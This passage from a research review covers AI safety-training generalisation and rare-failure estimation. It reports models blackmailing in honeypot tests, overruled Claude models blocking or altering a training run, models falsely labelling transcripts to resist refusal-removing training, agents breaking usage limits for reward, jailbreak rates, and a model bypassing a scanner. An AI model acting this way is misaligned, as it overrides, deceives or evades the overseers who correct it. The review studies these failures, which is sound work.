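The result in the second row surprised the researchers. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios built like the honeypots, and an AI judge kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation. Training on these transcripts was close to training on the test itself, yet it removed only a third of the misconduct. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that normally scores Claude's replies worked even worse. The researchers think this grader, like Claude, was poor at recognizing good behavior in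 such a setting. If so, developers cannot rely on automatic feedback to correct a weakness that the grader shares.

They then added an instruction while generating the responses, for example to act openly within established rules and leave final decisions to people, and deleted it before training. In one transcript produced without such an instruction, the model analyses its assignment and states that it will not sabotage a competitor. In one produced with it, the model also explains why altering the records would be wrong and how it could object openly. The model behaved well in every transcript in both sets, so the drop from 15% to 3% cannot come from showing better actions. Cutting the datasets to the same number of transcripts gave similar results.

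This finding is relevant to the coverage argument. A transcript in which the model merely leaves Kyle alone is consistent with both "do not blackmail people" and "do nothing dramatic in stories about e-mail". If the model also explains why it leaves him alone, the transcript rules out some of the narrower readings. The explanations here were in the visible reply, because the researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning.

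### Three million tokens of advice

In the last row of the table, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a power grid's automated defences need human approval before they can affect more than 10% of the network, and a security specialist for the grid asks whether to raise that limit because attacks are getting faster. Claude declines to pick a number. It replies that the decision should involve the grid's operators and leadership, and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the automated system more authority.

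These conversations contain no blackmail, and the AI takes no action in them. But training on 3 million tokens of them matched the result of training on about 85 million tokens of imitation honeypots. The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a broader set of tests, ahead of the models trained on either size of honeypot set. This is the most important comparison in the study because the imitation honeypots had lowered misconduct mainly on the problems they resembled.

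The conversational format alone did little to reduce misconduct. To produce the training data, Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to match the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training. Leaving out a similar revision of the users' questions raised misconduct only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

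The data were also less independent of the test than they look. Anthropic began by giving the model that would write the scenarios a summary of its concern, which was a model's willingness to take extreme action in its own interest. The advice therefore differed greatly from the test in form but targeted the same fault. Developers can do this only for faults they already know about.

### Documents, stories and unused tools

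Anthropic also tried, on a larger scale, to change how a model predicts an AI will behave. It generated blog posts, imitation academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and added stories in which an AI makes decisions for good reasons or handles a difficult conversation calmly. Training a model on a large mixture of these texts reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling when the training data reached about 350 million tokens.

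The advice was tested on Claude Sonnet 4, which had already had full safety training, and its figure is an average over three honeypots. The documents were tested on a model straight from pretraining, and the 19% is for blackmail alone. The results therefore don't show that advice works a hundred times better than documents. The two methods also serve different purposes. When the researchers turned the documents into questions and answers, the model learned the facts in the constitution less well.

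The result seems to conflict with OpenAI's experiment with similar documents, which found no detectable benefit in agentic tests. One possible reason is that OpenAI's models then went through long training with no safety data, which may have gradually removed the effect. Anthropic's models had a little chat training and, in a further experiment, reinforcement learning for harmlessness. In that experiment, the models that had read the documents kept their advantage throughout. The tests also differed, and a 65% blackmail rate leaves far more room for improvement than most tests do. Nobody has yet combined Anthropic's documents with OpenAI's later training, or OpenAI's documents with Anthropic's later training, which would help to explain the difference.

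The easiest change was to the chat environments used for reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues left the users' harmful requests unchanged, added descriptions of tools, and made the system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) longer and more varied. The tools were useless for the requests, and a human user was always present. Yet models trained on a mix that included these environments improved faster on the honeypots, where an AI acts alone.

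This result directly supports the coverage argument, because the subject of the requests stayed the same and only their context became more varied. However, the effect was modest. The study's summary describes a substantial reduction in misconduct, while the detailed results show a small but significant gain in the speed of improvement. The researchers also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the tool descriptions may not explain the whole effect.

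### A perfect score on a familiar test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on imitation honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to almost zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. These models differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker than the one between copies of Sonnet 4, but it illustrates the practical danger of training on a test. The developer can no longer tell from a good score whether the wider fault is gone.

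Some of the good behaviour also seems to have depended on the model recognising that it was being tested. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being evaluated raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. That is still far below Opus 4's rate, so recognising the test can explain only a small part of the improvement.

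Lynch and colleagues then tested later models in new scenarios to search for failures. In one scenario, the model runs experiments for an AI company and has objected to a training run on ethical grounds, but the project leader has overruled it. None of the Claude models secretly sabotaged the run, but several blocked or altered it without permission and told the team. Their counts ranged from 2 of 20 attempts for Opus 4.7 to 13 of 20 for Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 attempts and hid what it had done in 11.

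In a simpler experiment, models labelled whether another AI had obeyed its operator. In each transcript, that AI had refused, for instance because the work involved mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls, compared with 3.3% when told that the opposite label would have this effect. Models gave fewer wrong labels when they were allowed to decline, but Sonnet 4.6 still did so in 26.7% of calls. Even without that option, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 gave the wrong label in at most 14.4% of calls. However, the test was harder on Claude models because the researchers had chosen refusals by a Claude model on subjects that Claude models care about.

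The models gave a false answer to avoid assisting mass surveillance when they could have declined openly. Anthropic wants them to refuse such requests, so these failures do not look like a return to the AI of science fiction. Teaching a model the reasons for its values may help it apply them in new settings, but it may also give the model more grounds for overriding people there. This is speculation, because Lynch and colleagues compared finished models, not training data. They also searched deliberately for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so their rates are weak evidence of how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The results still show that a model can score zero on the original honeypots and fail in other agentic scenarios.

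### Safe and unsafe teachers

Anthropic's experiments all measure how far safety generalises, but none measures how far a comparable skill does. Slutzky and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison when they tested the idea behind their Lipschitz theorem. They trained each agent to copy one of two teachers on the same kind of task. Both teachers complete the task, but only one takes precautions. The researchers then measured the imitation error, the gap between the agent's actions and its teacher's on the same inputs, on training tasks and new ones.

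In the first experiment, a small neural network flies a simulated quadcopter drone to a target position. Each target is a separate task. The unsafe teacher heads for the target and ignores risks. One safe teacher stays out of forbidden cubes, and another has learned to cope with the worst pushes from a force of limited strength.

In the other experiment, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 creates and edits customer records in a text version of a web browser. GPT-5.2 is the teacher in both conditions. The safe version has extra instructions, such as to notify the user before saving personal information and to warn about invalid e-mail addresses.

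| Task | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden areas | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |

The agents copied all the teachers about equally well on the training tasks. On new tasks, the quadcopter's error was six to eight times as large with a safe teacher as with the unsafe one. For the customer records, the error rose by 7% from the training tasks to new ones with the unsafe teacher, and by 57% with the safe one. A shortage of safety examples cannot easily explain this, because every demonstration by the safe teacher was a safety example.

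In the quadcopter experiment, errors on the training tasks were about twice as high with the safe teachers, which makes the results a little less clean than they appear. For the teacher that withstands disturbances, this difference missed the researchers' threshold for significance by only 0.01. But the differences on the training tasks are tiny compared with the gap on new tasks.

A more serious problem is that the error counts any departure from the teacher, whether the agent flew through a forbidden area or took a harmless detour. The safe teacher for customer records also has a more complicated routine, since it must complete the task, check for problems and inform the user. An equally complicated routine with no connection to safety, such as an elaborate filing convention, might generalise just as badly. Adding a third teacher with such a routine would show whether the difficulty comes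 from safety or from complexity in general. Slutzky and colleagues' theory points towards complexity, so finding that complexity is the cause would not refute it, but would mean that safe behaviour with a simple rule could generalise well.

Their agents also learned only by imitation, which worked poorly for Kutasov and colleagues until they added reasons. It is unknown whether adding reasons would narrow the gap for the customer records.

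### Where learned compliance stops

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning and let it find its own way of obeying the rules. In a typical task, the model completes computing jobs on its own machine or through an external service, and its instructions limit the number of external requests. The software does not enforce the limit, and exceeding it earns a higher reward. A good solution within the limit always exists.

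Shen trained one copy of the model on the reward for work alone. Another copy received the same reward, minus a fixed penalty if it broke a rule at any point in the run. Each test task had one version with a tight limit and one with a generous limit. The generous version serves as a benign arm, because a model that had merely learned to avoid the external service would do badly on it.

| Result on external requests | Original model | Trained on work alone | Trained with penalty |
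|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeded the tight limit | 27% | 75% | 8% |
| Made lawful use of the generous limit | 69% | 100% | 94% |

In the middle column, rewarding useful work nearly tripled the violations, although the instructions stated the limit every time. In another run, only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded a violation, yet by the end the model broke the limit for profit in 98% of its attempts. Ordinary training for ability can therefore produce misconduct in agents, which matters for the dispute over Claude 4. Kutasov and colleagues may still be right that a gap in safety training explains the blackmail.

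The model trained with the penalty also complied very well when the limits were new and the permissions were reworded. It broke a rule for profit in 1 of 288 attempts, compared with 10 for the original model and 135 for the model trained on work alone. It complied less well when the limit applied to each account separately, a kind of rule absent from its training. In that test it committed some violation in 16% of attempts, compared with 34% for the original model.

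Shen then tested the same models on jobs with different rules. The model had to publish a finished product with an up-to-date test report and a valid approval, and the owner changed the requirements halfway through. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model finished the job without breaking a rule.

| Setting | Original model | Trained on work alone | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
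| Changing requirements | 67% | 53% | 89% |
| Changing requirements and changing permissions | 42% | 45% | 56% |
| Warehouse | 77% | 52% | 88% |
| Financial settlement | 56% | 33% | 83% |
| Manufacturing | 58% | 35% | 83% |
| Public services | 27% | 33% | 46% |

The 89% in the first row is 22 points above the original model's score. Shen's headline result, a rise from 53% to 89%, is larger because it starts from a model that training had made worse. When the job combined changing requirements with permissions that the owner withdrew and later restored, the model trained with the penalty scored 11 points higher than the one trained on work alone, but with 64 attempts each, that difference could easily be chance.

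The last four rows are the closest the study comes to mismatched generalisation. These jobs have the same structure and rules and differ only in their descriptions and tool names. The model trained with the penalty did all of the work correctly in every attempt in all four settings, but its compliance was 88% in the warehouse setting and 46% in the public services setting. The original model also did worst in the public services setting, so something in that description may have made the rules harder for any version to follow.

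In a different experiment, the safety gains did not transfer to new tasks. Shen trained a model with the penalty on software repair alone, and it then broke no rules in 48 repair attempts. On tasks about dividing up a budget, it broke a rule in 39 of 62 attempts, the same number as the original model. The model trained on repair without the penalty broke a rule in 46. The penalty therefore prevented an increase in rule-breaking but did not reduce it below the original level. Ability hardly transferred either. With generous permissions, Shen's measure of useful work on the budget tasks rose only from 0.632 to 0.646.

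### Reasoning about rules before answering

Some developers try to avoid the problem of coverage by teaching a model the rules themselves. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI did this for o1, an early reasoning model that writes out a chain of thought before it replies. OpenAI first trained the model to be helpful, without safety data. It then put the relevant safety policy in the prompt and had a model reason about the policy and answer. It removed the policy from the prompt before training on the reasoning and answers, so the model had to learn to recall the policy unaided. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning with a grader that could consult the policies. Anthropic's later method of deleting an instruction before training works in much the same way.

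OpenAI illustrates the method with a harmful request in ROT13, which GPT-4 mostly could not read. The prompt also told o1 not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message, recognised that the user wanted help avoiding the police, worked through the policy and refused. The reasoning turned a rare input into a common one before the model judged it. Broomfield and colleagues did the same outside the chain of thought by having GPT-4o restate disguised requests in plain English. Reasoning like o1's could also make Millidge's prediction come true, since it lets a model apply its judgement to anything it can decode.

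OpenAI reports that the training generalised strongly to out-of-distribution safety scenarios, but its announcement offers only this one transcript for encodings and gives no rates for encoded or non-English prompts. A single refusal doesn't show how reliably the model behaves this way. In the announcement's main comparison, o1 resists more jailbreaks than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refuses fewer harmless requests. Those models differ from o1 in far more than their safety data, so this is not a controlled training experiment. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had designed the jailbreaks against models that do not reason about policies, and he expects new ones aimed at the chain of thought.

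A follow-up by other researchers, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), attributes unsafe behaviour in such models to their base model. This resembles Anthropic's explanation of a return to the pretraining prior.

OpenAI has since moved towards training broader traits, and in June 2026 it described reinforcement learning that rewards qualities such as honesty and fairness in realistic conversations about health, law and business. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models broadly safer*, adding a small share of this data to the usual training mix improved the model on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone improved results on deception and on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating. Results on health also improved when the training data excluded health and science.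 If each benchmark had been equally likely to improve or worsen, 44 or more improvements would be extremely unlikely, although related benchmarks tend to move together. The count does not show how large the improvements were.

For other languages, the quality of the examples again matters more than their number. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, translating harmful requests from English raised their success rate against Olmo, a recent open model, from 0% to 13.7%. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes an attempt to prevent such jailbreaks by fine-tuning small models on the safe refusals of a larger one. Every small model became easier to jailbreak, by up to 16.6 percentage points, and the effect on languages outside the training data varied with the model. Removing ambiguous refusals of borderline requests from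 the data reduced or reversed the damage.

BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* extends about 1,000 English examples, each with a chain of thought about safety policy, to other languages. In this small experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, translating only the users' requests was not enough. The results suggest that the chain of thought needs translating too, since its language could determine whether the model was safe outside English.

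## Deployed traffic and the estimation of rare failures

Training experiments can show what makes a model misbehave, but not how often users encounter the failure, because researchers chose or invented every test. To estimate that frequency, they need a sample of real conversations, or a way to calculate the probability of failures too rare to appear in such a sample.

### Rare inputs and rare replies

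A failure can be rare because its input is rare. A model might answer half of all harmful requests in Igala, for instance, but receive hardly any. Such failures belong to the input tail. Failures in the output tail are rare because the model seldom gives the harmful reply, even when the request is common. Models pick their words partly at random, so a model might refuse a common harmful request in English 99,999 times and answer it once. A few dozen requests would expose the weakness in Igala if someone thought to test that language. Testers would easily think of the English request, but they would almost certainly not see the failure in a thousand attempts.

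*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied rare outputs by repeatedly giving small open models the same 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled tokens at random in the usual way and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

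Another model judged the replies, and its mistakes also add up over 10,000 attempts. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the requests as having produced a harmful answer, even if the tested model had refused every time. The judge's error rate must have been lower than that on Olmo's replies, but some of Llama's 74% could still be the judge's errors.

### Replaying recent conversations

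OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, announced in June 2026, covers both tails in the proportions in which they occur in ordinary use. It replays old conversations with a new model before release:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after a message from the user, which removes the old reply and everything that followed.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
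3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. Have a grading model count each known kind. If it flags 20 of 200,000 replies, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real traffic and compare.

One advantage is that simulated conversations give the new model few signs that it is being tested. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly all transcripts from traditional evaluations.

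OpenAI's announcement *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a trial on about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. The trial covered 20 behaviours, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, which for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 means a forecast of about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The announcement gives the largest errors as roughly tenfold, but the full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), reports a 21-fold error.

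The table gives some of the paper's results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
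| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

A forecast should at least beat the guess that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that theirs would, but the final analysis did not support it (p = 0.66). Their simulation beat that guess on 11 of the 20 behaviours, and on 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The announcement emphasises this second group. But a developer cannot know before release which behaviours will change that much, and a guess of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours selected because they changed.

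The simulation was better at predicting the direction of change. Across three releases, there were 13 cases with a change that large, and the simulation correctly predicted in 12 of them whether forbidden content would become more or less common. OpenAI's existing test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation's technical setup. Williams and colleagues could tell because they also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced its real rates but did not for some behaviours. They calculate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect setup.

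Agents are harder to replay because a model that repeated an old task on live systems could do damage. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tool responses for 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. A judge shown one real and one simulated continuation at first mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulating model had aids including the original session, the code as it was at the time, and records of past tool responses.

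### Rare inputs in ordinary traffic

Deployment Simulation measures the rate of each kind of misbehaviour across all inputs, so the results, like any average, hide a type of input on which the model does badly. The sample would often be too small to break down by input type. If 0.01% of conversations were in a certain language and one in a thousand of those contained a harmful request, the largest sample, 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, would include about 70 in that language, with a 7% chance that at least one contained a harmful request.

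The sample also leaves out some of the traffic most likely to contain unusual inputs. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and API traffic. People looking for forbidden answers may well prefer temporary chats, in which case the real rates of harmful compliance would be higher than the measured ones.

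Past traffic also predicts future traffic poorly, because a class of inputs that the model handles badly may become far more common once people discover it.

### A version for outsiders

Outside auditors cannot see private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat. This is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of the conversations with newer OpenAI models and compared the results with private traffic.

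Williams and colleagues report that forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. WildChat was less reliable for individual behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of its forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six behaviours most closely tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

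About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a greeting. An auditor could learn a fair amount from the sample about everyday chat, but very little about agentic settings or long conversations.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Even a perfect replay cannot measure behaviours that are absent from the sample. OpenAI says that in these experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. It had roughly 200,000 conversations from each of the three earlier models, and a behaviour occurring at that rate would be absent from a sample of that size 37% of the time.

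For a rarer failure the odds are much worse. If it occurs once in ten million messages, the chance that it appears at all in a random sample of one million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million messages would occur about 100 times in a billion. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, the failure would occur about 250 times a day.

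A sample with no failures still puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the rate. If a million messages contain no failures, the rate is probably below three in a million. At ChatGPT's volume, a rate of three in a million would mean 7,500 failures a day.

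The bound assumes that the trials are independent and that the grader catches every failure. A hundred messages from one user are not independent trials, and if the grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. The bound also applies only to the distribution that produced the sample. Ten thousand replies without a failure to harmful requests in English put the failure rate for such requests below 0.03%, but they give no bound on the rate for requests in Igala.

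Even when a random sample includes a rare class of input, the bound on that class's failure rate is much looser than the overall bound. Suppose a sample of a million messages contains no failures and includes 100 messages in a certain encoding. The bound is three in a million overall but 3% for the encoding. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 encoded messages, which a developer could get by waiting for 30 million random messages or by collecting encoded ones on purpose. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that future versions over-sample risky conversations and then correct the estimate for the over-sampling.

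### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of a small sample by measuring how close each request came to causing a failure. They define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A hundred requests may all meet with refusals although the model would answer one of them once in a thousand tries. Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast three quantities:

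- Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n requests.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n requests once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even when no single request looks dangerous. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

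The forecasts rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). They fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, then extend the line. Under this fit, every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p for the worst request by the same factor.

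Suppose the worst request in 100 typically has an elicitation probability p of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1%. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, when the number of requests grows tenfold. If it falls by a third with each of the next two tenfold increases, it reaches 3.1 and then 2.0, so the forecast is 4.6% for the worst request in 10,000 and about 13% for the worst in 100,000.

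To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests on each of several harmful subjects, made forecasts from at most 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with results from the rest. The forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test on actual replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

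The method assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the sample, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they don't. It also assumes that the tail continues smoothly, and mismatched generalisation is a reason to doubt this. If one request in 10,000 is in an encoding that the model fails to refuse, about nine out of ten samples of 1,000 will contain no such request. In those cases, the line fitted to the ten highest scores will not reflect the encoding, although about ten such requests would be expected among the next 100,000.

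### Sampling from a less safe model

For the output tail, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an old technique for estimating rare events. They fix a request and estimate its query risk, the probability that the model's reply to it is harmful. Instead of waiting for the model to fail, they draw k replies from an altered copy that fails often, and weight each one to undo the alteration:

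estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model writes the reply xᵢ, q(xᵢ) is the probability that the altered copy writes it, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise.

In an invented example, a request has only two possible harmful replies. The original model gives reply A with probability 0.00008 and reply B with probability 0.00002, so the true risk is 0.0001. A thousand samples from the original model would miss both replies about 90% of the time. The altered copy gives reply A with probability 0.16, so each A is weighted by 0.00008/0.16 = 0.0005. A thousand samples from the copy will include about 160 A replies, giving an estimate of 160 × 0.0005 / 1,000 = 0.00008, which is close to the true risk of 0.0001.

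The estimate can go wrong if the alteration happens to make reply B less likely. Suppose it lowers B's probability to 0.00001, which gives each B a weight of 2. In 99 runs out of 100, B never appears and the estimate is 20% too low. In the remaining run, a single B adds 2/1,000 and makes the estimate about 20 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but nobody looking at a typical run would notice that B was missing.

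Angell and colleagues make the copy less safe by pushing the model's activations away from refusal, using the same kind of direction that Aziz and colleagues used to restore refusals. They then limit the damage to the weights by blending the copy with the original model or by letting the original take over after the first few tokens.

Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, and overall the method needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as ordinary sampling. But 10,000 samples cannot confirm a probability much below one in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are far smaller, down to five in a trillion, and no direct count supports them.

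The estimates varied widely with the wording of the request. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around refusals. Phi-4's estimated chance of answering a question on spreading xenophobia was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. In ordinary sampling, the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner. A reply that is very rare under one wording can thus be fairly common under another, which limits what anyone can conclude from even a precise estimate for a single request.

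### Deeper tails and artificial prompts

Two papers from September 2026 extend this approach, one for each tail. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) also fixes the prompt and uses importance sampling, but it trains the altered copy to produce the rare event more often. A penalty discourages the training from concentrating on a few easy routes to the event and neglecting the others, as happened with reply B. The penalty can reduce this danger but not rule it out, because nothing in the samples shows that a route is missing from them.

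Yang and colleagues tested the method on events as rare as one in a billion. Estimating such a probability to within 10% by counting would take about 100 billion samples, so they chose events whose probability they could calculate in another way. In most tests, the event was that a target token appears somewhere in a reply of up to 50 tokens. One can estimate this probability without bias by adding up the probabilities that the model gives the target token at each step of an ordinary reply, until the token first appears. If the probability is one in a billion at each of ten steps, the reply contributes ten in a billion even if the token never appears.

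For GPT-2 Small and events rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples from the trained copy put 95% of the estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true value, on average. Training the copy and sampling from it took hundreds of times less compute than direct sampling. The advantage shrank to at most 11-fold when three tokens had to appear in any order. Harmful advice can take many more forms than three tokens, and the larger of the two models had only 2.6 billion parameters.

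Liu and colleagues draw every token from the original model instead of an altered copy. At intervals, their method sorts the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It copies the likeliest ones, drops some of the others and adjusts the weights of those it keeps, so that one reply with a weight of 0.001 may become ten with a weight of 0.0001 each. Poor sorting makes the final estimate noisier, but the estimate is still correct on average. Researchers can also reuse the samples if they change their definition of harm.

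There is no settled way to score estimates of rare failure rates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that underestimates can hide real failures while overestimates waste testing effort, and proposes a family of scoring rules for very small probabilities.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), the other September paper, studies the input tail without access to a model's internals. A probability over inputs is undefined until someone specifies how the inputs are generated, so Eshra and colleagues build their own distribution. They convert random numbers into 40-token strings using the vocabulary of a second model, called the surrogate. They then look for replies that run past 20,000 tokens or repeat endlessly, which are costly faults but not harmful advice.

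The search starts with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 100 with the worst replies, generates 900 variations whose replies are at least as bad, and repeats the selection. Each round narrows the search to a tenth of the remaining probability. In one test of Qwen3-14B, 33.1% of the replies crossed the limit after two rounds, giving an estimate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331, or about 0.33%. In four settings where direct sampling was practical, the average of five estimates fell within direct sampling's 95% interval.

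Changing the surrogate changed the results by up to two orders of magnitude. Nemotron-Nano-9B ran past the limit on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary and on 0.93% of those built from the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B. Both figures are valid because they are probabilities over different sets of prompts. Eshra and colleagues describe their results as controlled reference measures, not rates to expect in real use.

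The provider's safety filter for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also seemed to react to format. It blocked 73% of the random prompts, although nobody had written them to ask for anything harmful.

### Reports from products in use

Developers sometimes report that safeguards weaken under unusual conditions, such as long conversations. In August 2025, after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI acknowledged that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". According to the news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, the company said ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

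OpenAI's admission is important evidence because the company can see conversations that outsiders cannot and had little to gain from making it. It fits the coverage argument if safety training consisted mostly of short exchanges. But OpenAI gave no rate, and a long conversation would be riskier even if nothing degraded, because it contains more replies. If each reply had a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, a conversation with 200 replies would have an 18% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply. To show that length itself weakens refusals, OpenAI would have to place the same message early in some conversations and late in others and compare the replies. Earlier messages may also make the model more likely to agree with the user, which would be a case of competing objectives.

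OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described updates meant to help the model notice risk that builds up over time.

In July 2026 OpenAI reported on an internal agentic model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that existing deployment evaluations had not captured. They paused access, built new tests from these cases, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. According to IT Brief UK, the model had written openly that it was taking certain steps to bypass a scanner, and OpenAI found that models retained instructions less reliably over long runs.

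Replaying old conversations would probably not have helped much here, since earlier models had not worked alone for so long. Williams and colleagues concede that old conversations may not reveal risks that come with a new ability. Monitored use does sample the new conditions, but it finds a failure only after the model has acted.

Reports like these can show that a failure happens outside the laboratory and that existing tests missed it. They are much weaker evidence of how common the failure is or what caused it, because they cover only cases that somebody noticed and the developer chose to publish. If OpenAI had also stated how many long runs its staff monitored, and in how many the model misbehaved, outsiders could have calculated a failure rate and margin of error for that kind of use.
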